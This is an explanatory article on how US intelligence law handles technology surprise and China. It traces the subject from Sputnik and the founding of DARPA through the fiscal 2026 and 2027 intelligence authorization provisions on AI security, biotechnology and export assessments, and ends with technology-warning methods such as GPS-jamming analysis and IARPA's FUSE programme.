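# Technology surprise in US intelligence law and the framing of US-China competition as a race

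## What technology surprise means, and how Congress instructs the spy agencies

Technology surprise is a rival's technical advance, or new use of a known technology, that a government did not expect and is not ready for. The usual worry is that an enemy will have a weapon or military method that nobody planned for, with no time left to find a response. In the United States, the job of spotting such advances early enough to act is called technology warning. It falls largely to the intelligence community, a group of 18 agencies and offices coordinated by the Director of National Intelligence. Congress instructs them through the intelligence authorization act, a law it passes almost every year. Many of its recent instructions concern China or artificial intelligence.

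### Kinds of surprise

The people who work on the problem have no agreed definition of it. In April 2009 the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies (private bodies that advise the US government on science), gathered military commands and intelligence specialists for a one-day symposium. According to the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, the participants soon found that they shared no standard meaning for the term. They worked from a list of four types that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied:

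- A major breakthrough in science or engineering, which is rare. The symposium report has no example, but a later study of the US Army's research programmes, the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), offers stealth aircraft, which the United States developed in secret from the 1970s to get past Soviet radar.
- Secret progress that comes to light. At the end of the Cold War the United States learned that the Soviet Union had gone on producing biological agents, more than 21 years after Moscow pledged to stop.
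- Faster progress than anyone expected in a technology that everyone knows about. The participants' example was North Korea's nuclear programme. Technology transferred from abroad often explains the speed.
- A new use of technology that already exists, such as the hijackers' use of airliners as weapons on 11 September 2001. This takes imagination more than expertise.

These categories overlap. Stealth was both a breakthrough and a secret, and it drew on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, so the Soviet Union had produced some of the science behind the technology that surprised it. When the National Academies held a second symposium in April 2010, participants used only three categories: breakthroughs, new uses and unexpectedly rapid progress. Secrecy was no longer a separate category, which makes some sense because any of the other three can happen in secret.

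Sorting surprises by type is useful mainly because different types need different remedies. The committee behind the 2026 study thought investment in research was particularly well suited to dealing with breakthroughs and unexpected speed, but did not extend the claim to secret programmes or new uses. Researchers working at the edge of a field will notice how fast it is moving, but they won't find a hidden weapons plant that way. New uses may also be getting easier to develop. Participants in 2009 observed that technical competence was no longer the main barrier to combining technologies, because so many now come as ready-made components that almost anyone can plug together.

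The National Academies symposium identified four moments when a target might recognise a surprise: when somebody develops the technology, when an adversary decides to use it, when the adversary uses it, and when the target finds out. The last two coincide with a bomb, but months or years may pass before a victim discovers identity theft. The participants thought that the gap between use and discovery was growing, especially in cyberspace.

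A government may be surprised because it does not know of an advance. German forces in the Second World War kept trusting their Enigma cipher machine while the British read its traffic with the help of the Bombe, an early computing device whose existence Britain did not declassify until the mid-1970s. People may also know of the work but doubt that it will come to anything. In *Sputnik surprise*, its account of the events of 1957, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA writes that Soviet and American work on satellites was common knowledge, but many Americans never imagined that the Soviet Union would get to space first.

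A government may also know of an advance, believe in it and still be unprepared. The National Academies study gives an example from the air war over Germany involving chaff, metallic material that aircraft release to confuse enemy radar. The Germans understood the principle and had tested a similar weapon, but they stopped the programme for fear that the British would learn of it and respond. The British went ahead with their own version and used it against Germany. Michael Handel, a professor at the US Naval War College whom the study quotes, blamed the German policy for the loss of the defensive battle over the Reich.

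More spying would reduce ignorance. It does little when a government has the evidence but doesn't believe it, and nothing when a government has the warning and decides not to prepare. The 2026 study describes surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience, which fits the Enigma case well but the chaff case rather badly. A workable definition needs to include readiness as well as expectation.

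### Sputnik and the founding of ARPA

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 is the best-known American technology surprise, but it does not fit these distinctions neatly. The American public took it as a sign that the country had fallen behind. The rocket was more alarming than the satellite, because it meant the Soviet Union might already have, or soon have, a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Newspapers and politicians called the surprise an intelligence failure.

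Before Sputnik's launch, US intelligence agencies had what intelligence officers call strategic warning (they knew that a Soviet satellite was coming) but not tactical warning (they did not know the date). Ryan and Keeley (2017) reviewed the declassified record in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. In December 1955, the agencies predicted in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal type of assessment, that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957, they predicted in another estimate that it could do so before the end of that year. The CIA's director briefed President Eisenhower about this several times. Ryan and Keeley wrote for the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in clearing its name, but the estimates are dated before the launch.

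The Soviet Union launched a satellite first partly because Eisenhower had chosen not to hurry. In 1955 his administration could have backed an Army proposal that used the existing Redstone rocket. It chose the Navy's Vanguard instead, although two of that rocket's stages were still in development and it would not be ready before 1958, a year later. Vanguard offered better scientific instruments and looked civilian. Eisenhower wanted to keep military technology out of Soviet sight and avoid slowing the missile programme. He also hoped that a scientific satellite would establish every country's right to pass over another's territory in space, which would clear the way for spy satellites.

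Several advisers told Eisenhower that he was neglecting prestige. Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to the president, wrote in May 1955 that prestige made the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower did not think he was in a race. He said five days after Sputnik's launch that it had not raised his apprehensions "one iota", but hardly anyone believed him. Sputnik surprised the public. The government had foreseen the satellite but misjudged the reaction to it, which left the White House unprepared.

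On 7 February 1958, the administration set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) inside the Pentagon in response to the public's reaction to Sputnik. The agency became DARPA in 1972, when "Defense" was added to its name. In *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, Van Atta describes the founding as part of a broad reaction to the Sputnik launch, which in retrospect was not much of a technical achievement but had an enormous psychological effect.

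According to DARPA's *Strategic Vision*, from around 2009, the agency's original mission was to prevent technological surprise, and over time it took on a second aim of creating such surprise for adversaries. By 2016 DARPA was describing a national commitment to be "the initiator and not the victim" of strategic surprises, and its current mission statement puts creating surprise ahead of preventing it. A country can guard against many surprises by watching closely and keeping its forces adaptable, but to create one it has to reach a capability before its rival does.

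### How intelligence legislation works

DARPA funds research, while the intelligence agencies are responsible for giving warning, and Congress directs their work by statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation* (2012), Congress passed the first annual intelligence authorization act in 1978, after both chambers had set up intelligence committees. Congress uses an authorization act to permit spending and direct the agencies, and provides the money through a separate appropriations act.

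The National Security Act requires Congress to authorize intelligence activities specifically, yet no intelligence authorization act became law between December 2004 and October 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service, one-sentence clauses in the defence appropriations acts met the legal requirement during this period, allowing spending to continue. But the detailed instructions lapsed, which some observers thought had weakened congressional oversight.

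Congress now usually passes the act as part of a much larger one, the National Defense Authorization Act. Other committees attach their bills to it too, because Congress passes it every year. The intelligence act for fiscal year 2026 is Division F of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The one for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, is also Division F of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), between a State Department act and one on water projects.

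The 2027 bill shows the usual route. The Senate intelligence committee approved its version 14 to 3 in May 2026, and the House intelligence committee approved another in July. The House passed the wider defence bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which both chambers still had to pass. By this stage most members are voting on warships, military pay and intelligence together. A provision can change or vanish at any of these steps, so a committee's bill is a poor guide to what the law will require.

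Much of the act is secret. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2027, a total that the law requires the Director of National Intelligence to disclose. The breakdown is in a classified annex, whose Schedule of Authorizations has the legal status of public law. The president and the appropriations committees receive the annex, and any senator may inspect it under Senate rules. The public can therefore read at least part of what Congress has told the agencies to do about Chinese technology, but cannot see how much money is provided for that work.

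Each committee also publishes a report with its bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is typical. It explains the bill section by section, then gives the agencies further orders under the heading "Committee Comments and Direction". Some of these orders appear nowhere in the bill. Congress does not enact this text and the president does not sign it, but the committees still expect agencies to obey it. In a statement in the Congressional Record (2020), they wrote that they "view" their directions "as requiring compliance by the Executive Branch". Five years later, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which sets out what the two committees agreed, said more firmly that the executive branch "shall comply" with the directions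 in both reports. An agency that ignores these directions has to deal with the same committees the following year.

The instructions also differ in what they demand. A binding duty, usually marked by the word "shall" in the statute, obliges an agency to act, but the agency may still fail to do so. The intelligence act for fiscal year 2025 required the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later, the Senate and House intelligence committees noted that the group did not exist and that the agencies had not responded to repeated inquiries. The committees ordered it again, with a deadline of 30 days.

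A reporting duty requires an agency to tell Congress something, normally by a set date, but does not commit anyone to act on the findings. In its 2026 report, for instance, the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an assessment of how well the agencies can follow China's plans for the space between the Earth and the Moon, along with a plan to do better and the plan's cost. Such a duty may still change what an agency pays attention to, since somebody has to write the report.

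A "sense of Congress" provision is weaker still. It states an opinion and has no force of law, even in a bill that the president signs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016). Agencies watch these provisions anyway, because Congress may impose a binding requirement if they ignore its opinion. The intelligence committees also state opinions of their own this way. Their explanatory statement for 2026 includes their "sense" that agencies should seek to evaluate the training data and model weights of AI systems before adopting them, though an agency could legally decline.

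### China and the language of a race

The term "critical and emerging technologies" recurs in this legislation and in the arguments around it. It refers to technologies that the US government lists as important to national security. The White House published such a list in 2020 and revised it in 2022 and 2024. The list includes AI, biotechnology and semiconductors. Other documents also use the term. For example, the Senate Intelligence Committee supports efforts to stop the illicit transfer of critical and emerging technologies to "countries of concern".

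China now comes first among those countries, but it did not always. Participants in the 2009 symposium discussed it as a possible source of surprise and agreed that it was at once a competitor in pursuit of American technology, a collaborator, an economic rival, a potential adversary and a major investor in the US economy. The official language hardened in the following decade. The National Security Strategy of December 2017 named China and Russia together as powers challenging the United States, and the strategy of October 2022 called China the only competitor with both the intent and, increasingly, the means to reshape the international order. China seems to have become the main named rival during those five years. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) listed the Chinese Communist Party ahead of Russia and Iran among key adversaries in its summary of the 2027 bill.

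The same summary quotes the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, commending the bill for its "particularly strong focus on the global AI race". Race framing here means describing US-China technological competition as a contest with a finish line, one winner and heavy losses for the loser. Crawford uses the word "race" but doesn't spell out those elements. Rockefeller's 1955 memo is a fuller example, and its framing is easier to defend because there was an event that only one country could do first. It is much less obvious what would count as the finish in AI. The 2009 participants described a rival that the United States competed with, traded with and learned from, but not a race, since there was no date on which either side would have won.

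## What the laws and bills require

The permanent law on this subject requires the intelligence agencies to help the United States keep its "leadership" in technology. Unlike the race Crawford spoke of, this duty has no end point while the law stands. Congress enacted the law on 15 March 2022, and it is now section 3243 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, which covers the intelligence agencies.

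### A report on leadership every four years

At least once every four years, the Director of National Intelligence must send the congressional intelligence committees a report on the intelligence community's technology strategy. The strategy must support US leadership in the critical and emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Director prepares the report in coordination with the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Secretary of Commerce, and the heads of any other agencies that the Director thinks appropriate. Each report must contain:

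1. An assessment of the technologies critical to national security, particularly those in which hostile countries "match or surpass" US leadership or are poised to do so.
2. A review of the intelligence community's current technology policies, including its long-term goals.
3. The industries and supply chains that the Director considers most important to national security.
4. Opportunities to protect the leadership of the United States and its allies, including through export controls, screening of foreign investment, and counterintelligence.
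5. The areas of research and development that are critical to national security, including those on which private companies do not focus.
6. Recommendations for developing talent in these technologies and for helping the agencies recruit and keep skilled people.
7. Opportunities to improve US leadership, such as international partnerships, new markets and joint research.
8. A technology annex on how the agencies will choose, develop and field the technologies they need for their own work.
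9. Anything else that the Director thinks Congress needs to know about the strategy.

Only the first item is directly about rivals' progress. It covers a technology if a hostile country has caught up with the United States in it or soon will. Soviet rocketry in 1957 would have met this test, since the agencies had predicted that a Soviet satellite could fly before the end of that year. But a small group or a weak country can cause a surprise without meeting the test. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 had no technology that matched anything American, and North Korea's nuclear programme moved faster than people expected but never came close to the American one.

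The statute does not define leadership, so the Director has to choose a measure. A lead can mean being months ahead, having the more capable system, or using the technology more widely. If American companies had the best AI models but Chinese factories and armed forces were putting theirs to use faster, one Director could truthfully report that US leadership was secure, and the next, using a different measure, that it was slipping.

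Several items also require policy advice. American intelligence officers traditionally describe threats and leave the response to others, partly to avoid accusations of bending their findings to suit a policy they favour. An office that also has to propose remedies may be tempted to overstate the problem. Under section 3243, the Director looks for uses of export controls and investment screening in the same document that assesses how close rivals have come.

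The first report was due by 15 March 2023. If the Director met that date, the second is due by March 2027, unless Congress repeals the requirement first. The statute allows the Director to classify the technology annex but gives no such permission for the rest of the report, which suggests that Congress expected most of it to be unclassified. However, the statute does not require anyone to publish the report. Congress has created so many reporting requirements like this one that the next section of the U.S. Code requires the Director to list them every year and recommend which ones to repeal or change.

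### Where the word "surprise" appears

The word "surprise" does not appear in section 3243, in the AI, biotechnology or China provisions of the fiscal 2026 act, or in the AI title of the Senate's bill for fiscal 2027. None of them orders an agency to prevent technology surprise. The Senate Intelligence Committee also did not use the word when it explained its AI provisions one by one in its August 2026 report.

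The term "technology surprise" appears mostly in mission statements and outside advice, such as DARPA's mission and the titles of two National Academies studies. The concern behind it was also central to the work of a national commission that Congress created to review the intelligence agencies' research programmes. The commission reported in 2013 that the agencies made only a limited effort to learn what adversaries intended in research and development, especially outside the military field. It thought that failure here could do faster and worse damage than failure in any other intelligence work.

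The word "warning" does appear in the Senate's 2027 bill. Section 611 would create a China-Taiwan Strategic Warning Task Force to give notice of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, not to look for technical advances in general.

If officials learn of a rival's advance in time to prepare for it but the rival stays ahead, an intelligence agency has met a duty to prevent surprise and fallen short of a duty to support leadership. But Congress does order technology warning under other names. For example, the fiscal 2026 act requires a strategy for closing "intelligence gaps" about Chinese investment in American biotechnology.

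### Guarding American AI against theft

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, opened an Artificial Intelligence Security Center in 2023. Congress wrote the center into law in December 2024, through section 6504 of the intelligence act for fiscal year 2025. The center's initial duties were to write guidance on countering attacks that manipulate AI systems or extract information from them, and to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems.

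A year later, section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act required the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI systems, especially those that make AI unusually hard to protect. The guidance must also cover ways to detect, resist and recover from attacks.

Another part of section 6601, which comes closer to technology warning, requires the director to identify which parts of the AI supply chain or development process would help a hostile state's own AI progress if it gained access to them. To do that, the NSA needs to know what is limiting that state's progress. For example, a country that is short of chips gains little from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it cannot run the model. Theft can also cause surprise directly by speeding up a rival's programme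 without warning.

No company has to follow the guidance. The director may work with companies and researchers on it and may provide them with computing resources, but their participation is voluntary. The director must publish the guidance but can do so at a classified level and choose who receives it. Section 6601 sets no deadline.

The House Intelligence Committee had used a different name, the "AI security playbook", in its own bill, the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). House members had first proposed the playbook in June 2025 in a separate bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. That bill contained close equivalents of the tasks in section 6601, but it would also have had the NSA identify what levels of security, if any, would need substantial government involvement in building or overseeing highly advanced AI. The NSA would also have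 had to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a secure government environment.

The enacted section includes neither of those tasks. Congress kept the technical advice but left out the most contentious question in the original proposal, whether the government might one day need to take over some AI development to keep it from rivals.

### Watching foreign technology

The 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Most of its deadlines are counted from that date.

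Section 6623 gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days, until 16 February 2026, to develop a strategy for handling foreign intelligence on critical and emerging technologies. The strategy must cover how the agencies collect and analyse this intelligence, and how they share it with departments responsible for regulation, research, public health, export controls and financial measures. The Director then had 30 days to send Congress a copy.

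The section addresses a common weakness in warning, where an analyst may understand a Chinese advance but the official who decides on export licences has never heard of it. However, it requires only a strategy, and the agencies could write a good one while still sharing very little information.

Section 6708 is the provision in the act that most resembles traditional technology warning by intelligence officers. It requires a National Intelligence Estimate, the type of formal assessment that predicted the Soviet satellite. The estimate must cover China's progress in biotechnology and any other field of science or technology that the Director considers related. It is due to the intelligence and appropriations committees by 18 December 2026.

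The U.S. Congress did not order a similar estimate of Chinese AI in the unclassified act, though the classified annex may contain one. The act has four sections under the heading of artificial intelligence, and they deal with protecting American AI, using it, and removing a Chinese product. Its six sections on biotechnology pay more attention to what the agencies know about foreign work:

- Six agencies and offices, including the CIA and the NSA, must each name a senior official for biotechnology.
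- The Director must develop a plan for declassifying intelligence on biotechnological threats, or lowering its classification, so that the agencies can share it with allies and companies.
- The Director must count the "exact number of personnel" in each agency who work on biological weapons and, separately, on other biotechnology threats.
- The Director must produce a strategy for learning more about China's investment in American biotechnology and its acquisition of intellectual property.

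Congress probably did not know how many people were doing this work when it ordered the headcount. It may have thought that the agencies were neglecting biotechnology, while AI was getting enough attention without a statute, but the act gives no reason for treating the two differently.

Section 6707 creates the post of manager for all intelligence collection on China; the post will end on 31 December 2030. Section 6706 requires the Director to list Chinese businesses, research institutions and other bodies that support the People's Liberation Army, including those that adapt civilian technology for military use. The agencies must send Congress this list three times, a year apart. The list could help identify new uses of existing technology, which an assessment of who leads in a technology is likely to miss.

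The same law, the National Defense Authorization Act, gives the Pentagon a similar job. Section 1535, which is in the act's defence part rather than its intelligence division, directs the Secretary of Defense to create an AI Futures Steering Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the committee must shape the department's strategy for advanced AI, analyse how the associated technologies are developing and what effects they have, and identify the resources the department will need.

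The steering committee combines forecasting with planning, which makes sense because a warning from the intelligence agencies is useless if nobody in the Pentagon plans around it. Germany similarly lost much of the value of its early knowledge of chaff because it stopped preparing. However, the committee's analysts work for the department that will ask for the money, so they have a motive to find that the department needs more.

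### Rules for the agencies' own AI

Many of the AI provisions concern the software that agencies run on their own computers. Section 6604, which covers the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is titled a "prohibition" but works through standards that the Director of National Intelligence had to draw up by 16 February 2026. The standards must require agencies and their contractors to remove the DeepSeek application, and any successor, from national security systems. They must also include exceptions for research and national security purposes, and rules to limit the risk.

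Those exceptions are important for warning because testing a rival's AI is one of the easiest ways to learn how far it has come. A complete ban would have made that harder for the people who most need to know.

The ban for intelligence systems is also narrow, because it applies to only one company's application. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's counterpart, Section 1532, covers DeepSeek, the related firm High Flyer, and AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Senate committee's 2027 bill would extend the intelligence rule to any product or service from Chinese entities on three existing US government lists.

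Other provisions are meant to help the agencies adopt AI faster and test it better. Section 6602 requires each agency's chief AI officer to promote sharing custom-built code and models with other agencies. Section 6603 calls for common standards for testing AI models, including for safety, with more demanding tests where the risk is greater. It also clarifies that these rules do not authorise any officer to have a vendor alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint.

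Section 6621 requires the heads of six intelligence bodies to measure how successfully they are adopting new technology. By this measure, a lead depends on how well agencies use technology, whereas the assessment under section 3243 is mainly about who has the better technology. An agency with the best AI can still be slow to notice a surprise if its analysts do not use it.

### The Senate bill for fiscal 2027

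On 8 December 2026, negotiators released a single intelligence act to replace the two committees' bills for fiscal 2027, neither of which had become law. The bills are therefore evidence of what each committee wanted.

Section 303 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would abolish the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, which is meant to help agencies find and adopt commercial technology. The Director would have 90 days to wind it down. The section would also abolish other posts, including that of chief data officer for the intelligence community. In its section-by-section analysis, the committee lists the repeals without explaining them.

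The Senate bill would also cut the public part of the account that pays for the Director's office and its coordinating work by 16 percent, from the roughly $679 million Congress authorized for fiscal 2026 to $568 million. The account also includes a classified amount, so the change in total funding may differ. The committee would require many new reviews and reports on AI from the Director while reducing public funding for the office that has to write them. It may expect the individual agencies to do more of the work.

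Section 701 would set up a three-year pilot programme at the AI Security Center for sharing intelligence with AI companies. The committee describes these companies as developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The bill's definition, however, covers companies that develop, deploy or operate AI models or the infrastructure behind them and also supply an intelligence agency or the Pentagon, so it would exclude a leading developer that supplies neither.

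Under the pilot, the NSA could tell companies about foreign attempts to break into their systems, sabotage their models, or extract and copy a model's abilities. Companies could use the intelligence only to counter malicious foreign activity and could not share it with outsiders without permission. The law would exempt from public disclosure anything the companies told the government in return. The committee also ruled out using the pilot to set standards or best practices for AI development, so the NSA could warn a company about a threat but could not use the pilot to require better security.

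The pilot could help companies and agencies warn each other. Companies may see attacks on their servers before any agency does, and the agencies may know who is behind them. But only participants would benefit, and the NSA could wait until 90 days before the programme ended to send Congress its evaluation.

Under Section 707, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, would study how the agencies' use of AI might contribute to inadvertent escalation, where a crisis gets worse although neither side intended it. The committee lists possible causes, including analysis that fails to weigh other explanations, automatic sorting of satellite images or intercepted signals, and decisions made under too much time pressure for independent verification.

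The researchers would simulate some of these scenarios, find out where misunderstandings are most likely, and look for ways to prevent them. They would have to start within 90 days of enactment, if money was available, and brief Congress within 180 days. This could leave only three months, which is enough time for an exercise and a list of problems, but probably not for reliable evidence of how often the problems occur.

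This is worth studying because a government that fears surprise will want to react quickly, and AI lets it. If the system has mistaken a routine military exercise for preparations to attack, a quick reaction makes the error more dangerous. Section 708 would have the same research body study what happens when an adversary's AI interacts directly with the agencies' systems. Researchers would run demonstrations with frontier models to find vulnerabilities, including any that might result from faster AI development abroad.

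Section 709 would give the agencies a much larger role in trade. At least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted an export licence for AI technology, the Director would have to send the president and the intelligence committees a written assessment of the risks. The definition of AI technology covers American model weights, chipmaking equipment and certain advanced chips. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the national intelligence estimates, would lead the assessment.

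Each assessment would cover ten subjects, including how well the receiving country controls its own exports, whether it has let AI technology reach China or Russia, and what the buyer is likely to do with the goods. The agencies would also have to judge how any leakage would affect the United States' ability to keep "a significant competitive advantage in frontier artificial intelligence development", and whether the export would reinforce US "dominance" in AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's wording here is closer to race language than Congress's wording in section 3243, though it still doesn't specify an endpoint.

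The bill makes no exception for small shipments or close allies, so either the Council would have to write many assessments or the Commerce Department would grant far fewer licences. The duty would also apply before the United States joined "an agreement on artificial intelligence" with any foreign government. Read literally, the requirement covers an AI safety agreement with China as well as a chip sale to a friendly state, so a rule about proliferation could also slow diplomacy.

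Six of the eleven sections in the AI title are about the agencies' own use of AI. For example, the committee would require labels on AI outputs that help select targets for lethal attacks, and recurring classified reports on new uses of AI before agencies adopt them. Section 704 would add a research test-bed to the AI Security Center.

### The House bill for fiscal 2027

The House Intelligence Committee wrote its bill behind closed doors, which is usual for this legislation, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The committee's summary puts more emphasis on adopting AI. The bill would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence and cyber missions, but the summary contains no figure.

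The House bill would also designate a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer for the intelligence community, to coordinate work across the agencies. Congress already gave the holder of that title several duties in the 2026 act, including setting the standards for testing AI models, so the House committee seems to be formalizing a post that Congress had assumed existed.

Other provisions would "codify and expand" the AI Security Center and strengthen requirements for sharing information on AI threats and safety. The committee also wants the agencies to evaluate AI tools for handling open-source intelligence, which is information anyone can obtain legally. These evaluations may be the House bill's most useful contribution to technology warning, because scientists in other countries publish much of their work openly and no agency has enough staff to read it all.

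The two committees agree that the agencies should use more AI and protect it better. The Senate committee attached more conditions, including reviews of targeting, research on escalation and assessments of exports. Some of that difference may come from comparing the Senate committee's full bill with the House committee's summary, which does mention safety.

### Deadlines and publication

Most of these duties end with a document that only the executive branch or a few congressional committees will see, so outsiders will often be unable to tell whether an agency did its work on technology warning, let alone how well. By contrast, section 6704 of the 2026 act requires the Director to post a report on the personal wealth of the Chinese Communist Party's leaders on a public website.

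| Provision | Duty | Deadline | Public result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3243 (law) | Report on technology strategy and US leadership | First by 15 March 2023, then at least every four years | Not required; the annex may be classified |
| 2026 act, section 6601 (law) | NSA guidance against theft of AI | None | Publication required, but may be at a classified level |
| 2026 act, section 6604 (law) | Standards for removing DeepSeek | 16 February 2026 | Not required |
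| 2026 act, section 6623 (law) | Strategy for sharing intelligence on emerging technologies | 16 February 2026, with a copy to Congress within 30 days of completion | Not required |
| 2026 act, section 6708 (law) | National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese biotechnology | 18 December 2026 | Not required |
| Senate 2027 bill, section 701 (proposal) | Pilot for sharing intelligence with AI companies | Start within 180 days of enactment | Unclassified report to Congress; publication not required |
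| Senate 2027 bill, section 707 (proposal) | Research on AI and inadvertent escalation | Start within 90 days of enactment; briefing within 180 days | Not required |
| Senate 2027 bill, section 709 (proposal) | Risk assessment before AI export licences and agreements | At least 90 days before each one | Unclassified report to the president and Congress; publication not required |

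## How agencies try to see a surprise coming

Congress orders assessments and strategies but mostly leaves the method to the agencies. No agency can follow every technology in every country, so its analysts have to choose a few, look for signs of progress, judge how serious the signs are, and persuade somebody to act. In 2003 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the armed forces, asked outside scientists for help with this work. Its Technology Warning Division was supposed to spot, as early as possible, any technical advance that might end American forces' superiority. The resulting National Research Council report, *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), proposed a method and applied it to dozens of technologies.

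### From choosing a technology to issuing a warning

Listing technologies that will matter to armies in 15 years is fairly easy, and the committee had seen many such lists. In 2001 a CIA-sponsored panel put wireless communications, gene therapy and image understanding among the technologies likely to affect national security most by 2015. It put alternative energy in its lowest tier, for technologies it expected to fall just short of steady adoption. Wireless communications was a good choice, but by 2015 wind and solar power made up a large share of the world's new generating capacity, and Chinese companies made most of the solar panels.

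The committee thought that the agencies had enough lists, and started instead by asking which military capabilities the United States most needed to keep. Analysts then take the adversary's side and look for technologies that could threaten one of those capabilities. This search includes cheap combinations of old technology, such as the roadside bombs that insurgents were using in Iraq, which would never appear on a list of scientific breakthroughs. The drawback is that analysts will only look for threats to what military planners already value. The committee worried that too much rigour would make analysts overlook threats in new ways. It also thought that they had spent too long looking for rivals who were catching up with the United States, and could miss one who had overtaken it.

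The next step is to list the "observables", signs that someone is developing or adopting the technology. Many are public, including scientific papers, patents, job advertisements and export orders. In 2018 a Chinese state-run newspaper published a series on nearly three dozen technologies for which China depended on imports, including the high-strength steel in aircraft landing gear, according to testimony on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A halt in publication can also be a sign. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

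Agencies still need intercepted messages, human sources and satellite photographs to find programmes that a government is hiding, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. They also need them to learn what a government means to do with a technology that everyone has.

With this evidence, the analyst makes three judgements. The first is how hard the technology would be for an adversary to get. At Level 1 anyone can buy it online, at Level 2 it takes up to a few hundred thousand dollars, and at Level 3 it takes millions or billions, which usually means a government. The analyst also judges the consequence for American forces, from a nuisance to the loss of a critical capability. For maturity, the committee adapted four labels that the Defense Intelligence Agency had borrowed from weather forecasting:

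- **Futures:** a threat is possible, but there are no signs of one yet. Analysts work out what signs to look for.
- **Watch:** analysts monitor publications and communications for breakthroughs.
- **Warning:** the signs indicate that somebody has a working prototype.
- **Alert:** a known adversary has the capability in service.

The committee liked these labels because they do not require a date, and it thought predicted dates were almost always wrong. It was probably right, but an official deciding whether to fund a defence this year or in five years will still want a date.

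Finally, the agency decides how much effort each technology deserves and sends requests to intelligence collectors. The requests have to be specific enough for a collector who knows nothing about the technology. The agency then revises its assessment using what they collect, and may issue a new report if the label changes.

### GPS jamming, worked through

Many American bombs and shells use GPS, the satellite navigation system, to find their targets. An adversary could jam GPS by drowning out the faint satellite signal with noise, or spoof it by sending a false signal that leads the weapon astray.

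The National Research Council committee suggested several signs that someone might jam or spoof GPS. Commercial radio equipment that worked near the GPS frequencies would make jamming easy, and it was already on sale. An attempt to capture a GPS unit with its encryption equipment, or to imitate the movements of the satellites, would point to spoofing.

The committee rated jamming as Level 1 and Alert, meaning that anyone could do it and an adversary already had the capability. Iraqi forces had used GPS jammers against the United States in 2003. The committee rated spoofing as Level 3 and Watch, because it required a major investment and nobody was known to have done it. Under "consequence", the committee wrote only that adversaries would get better and cheaper jammers and spoofers. It did not describe how these would affect a battle, which a general would need to know.

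The committee left the last steps to the agency. A sensible agency might have put most of its collection effort into spoofing, where it knew least, and sent the jamming assessment straight to weapons designers.

The jamming assessment was right. Soldiers in Ukraine now routinely use backpack-sized jammers containing cheap software-defined radios, according to a retired US Air Force officer writing in War on the Rocks. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported Ukrainian assessments that fewer than 10 percent of America's GPS-guided Excalibur shells were still hitting their targets. The committee had warned the Pentagon about jamming almost 20 years earlier. It had also warned that adversaries could build large numbers of small drones from off-the-shelf parts, about a decade before Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from commercial drones in Mosul.

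The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, thought this was the usual pattern. *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010) distinguished "known" surprises, for which the evidence is clear but the country hasn't prepared, from "surprising" ones, which are buried among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. Armed forces are rarely surprised that a technology exists, and the board thought the main failure in both cases was in deciding which possibilities to act on, and how strongly. It wanted a new Pentagon office that would give senior leaders options for a response along with each warning. This would make warnings harder to ignore, but someone would still have to take money from an existing programme to pay for the response.

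### Searching scientific papers for new fields

Experts' judgements are slow and hard to check, so the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, tried to automate the early steps. It ran a programme called FUSE from 2011 to 2017. Its premise, according to IARPA's *FUSE*, was that a new technology "leaves discernible traces" in scientific papers and patents. Software would read this literature in English and Chinese and flag emerging fields for an analyst to examine. Dewey Murdick, the programme's founding manager, told Federal News Network that FUSE was "basically ingesting" the world's public scientific, technical and patent literature.

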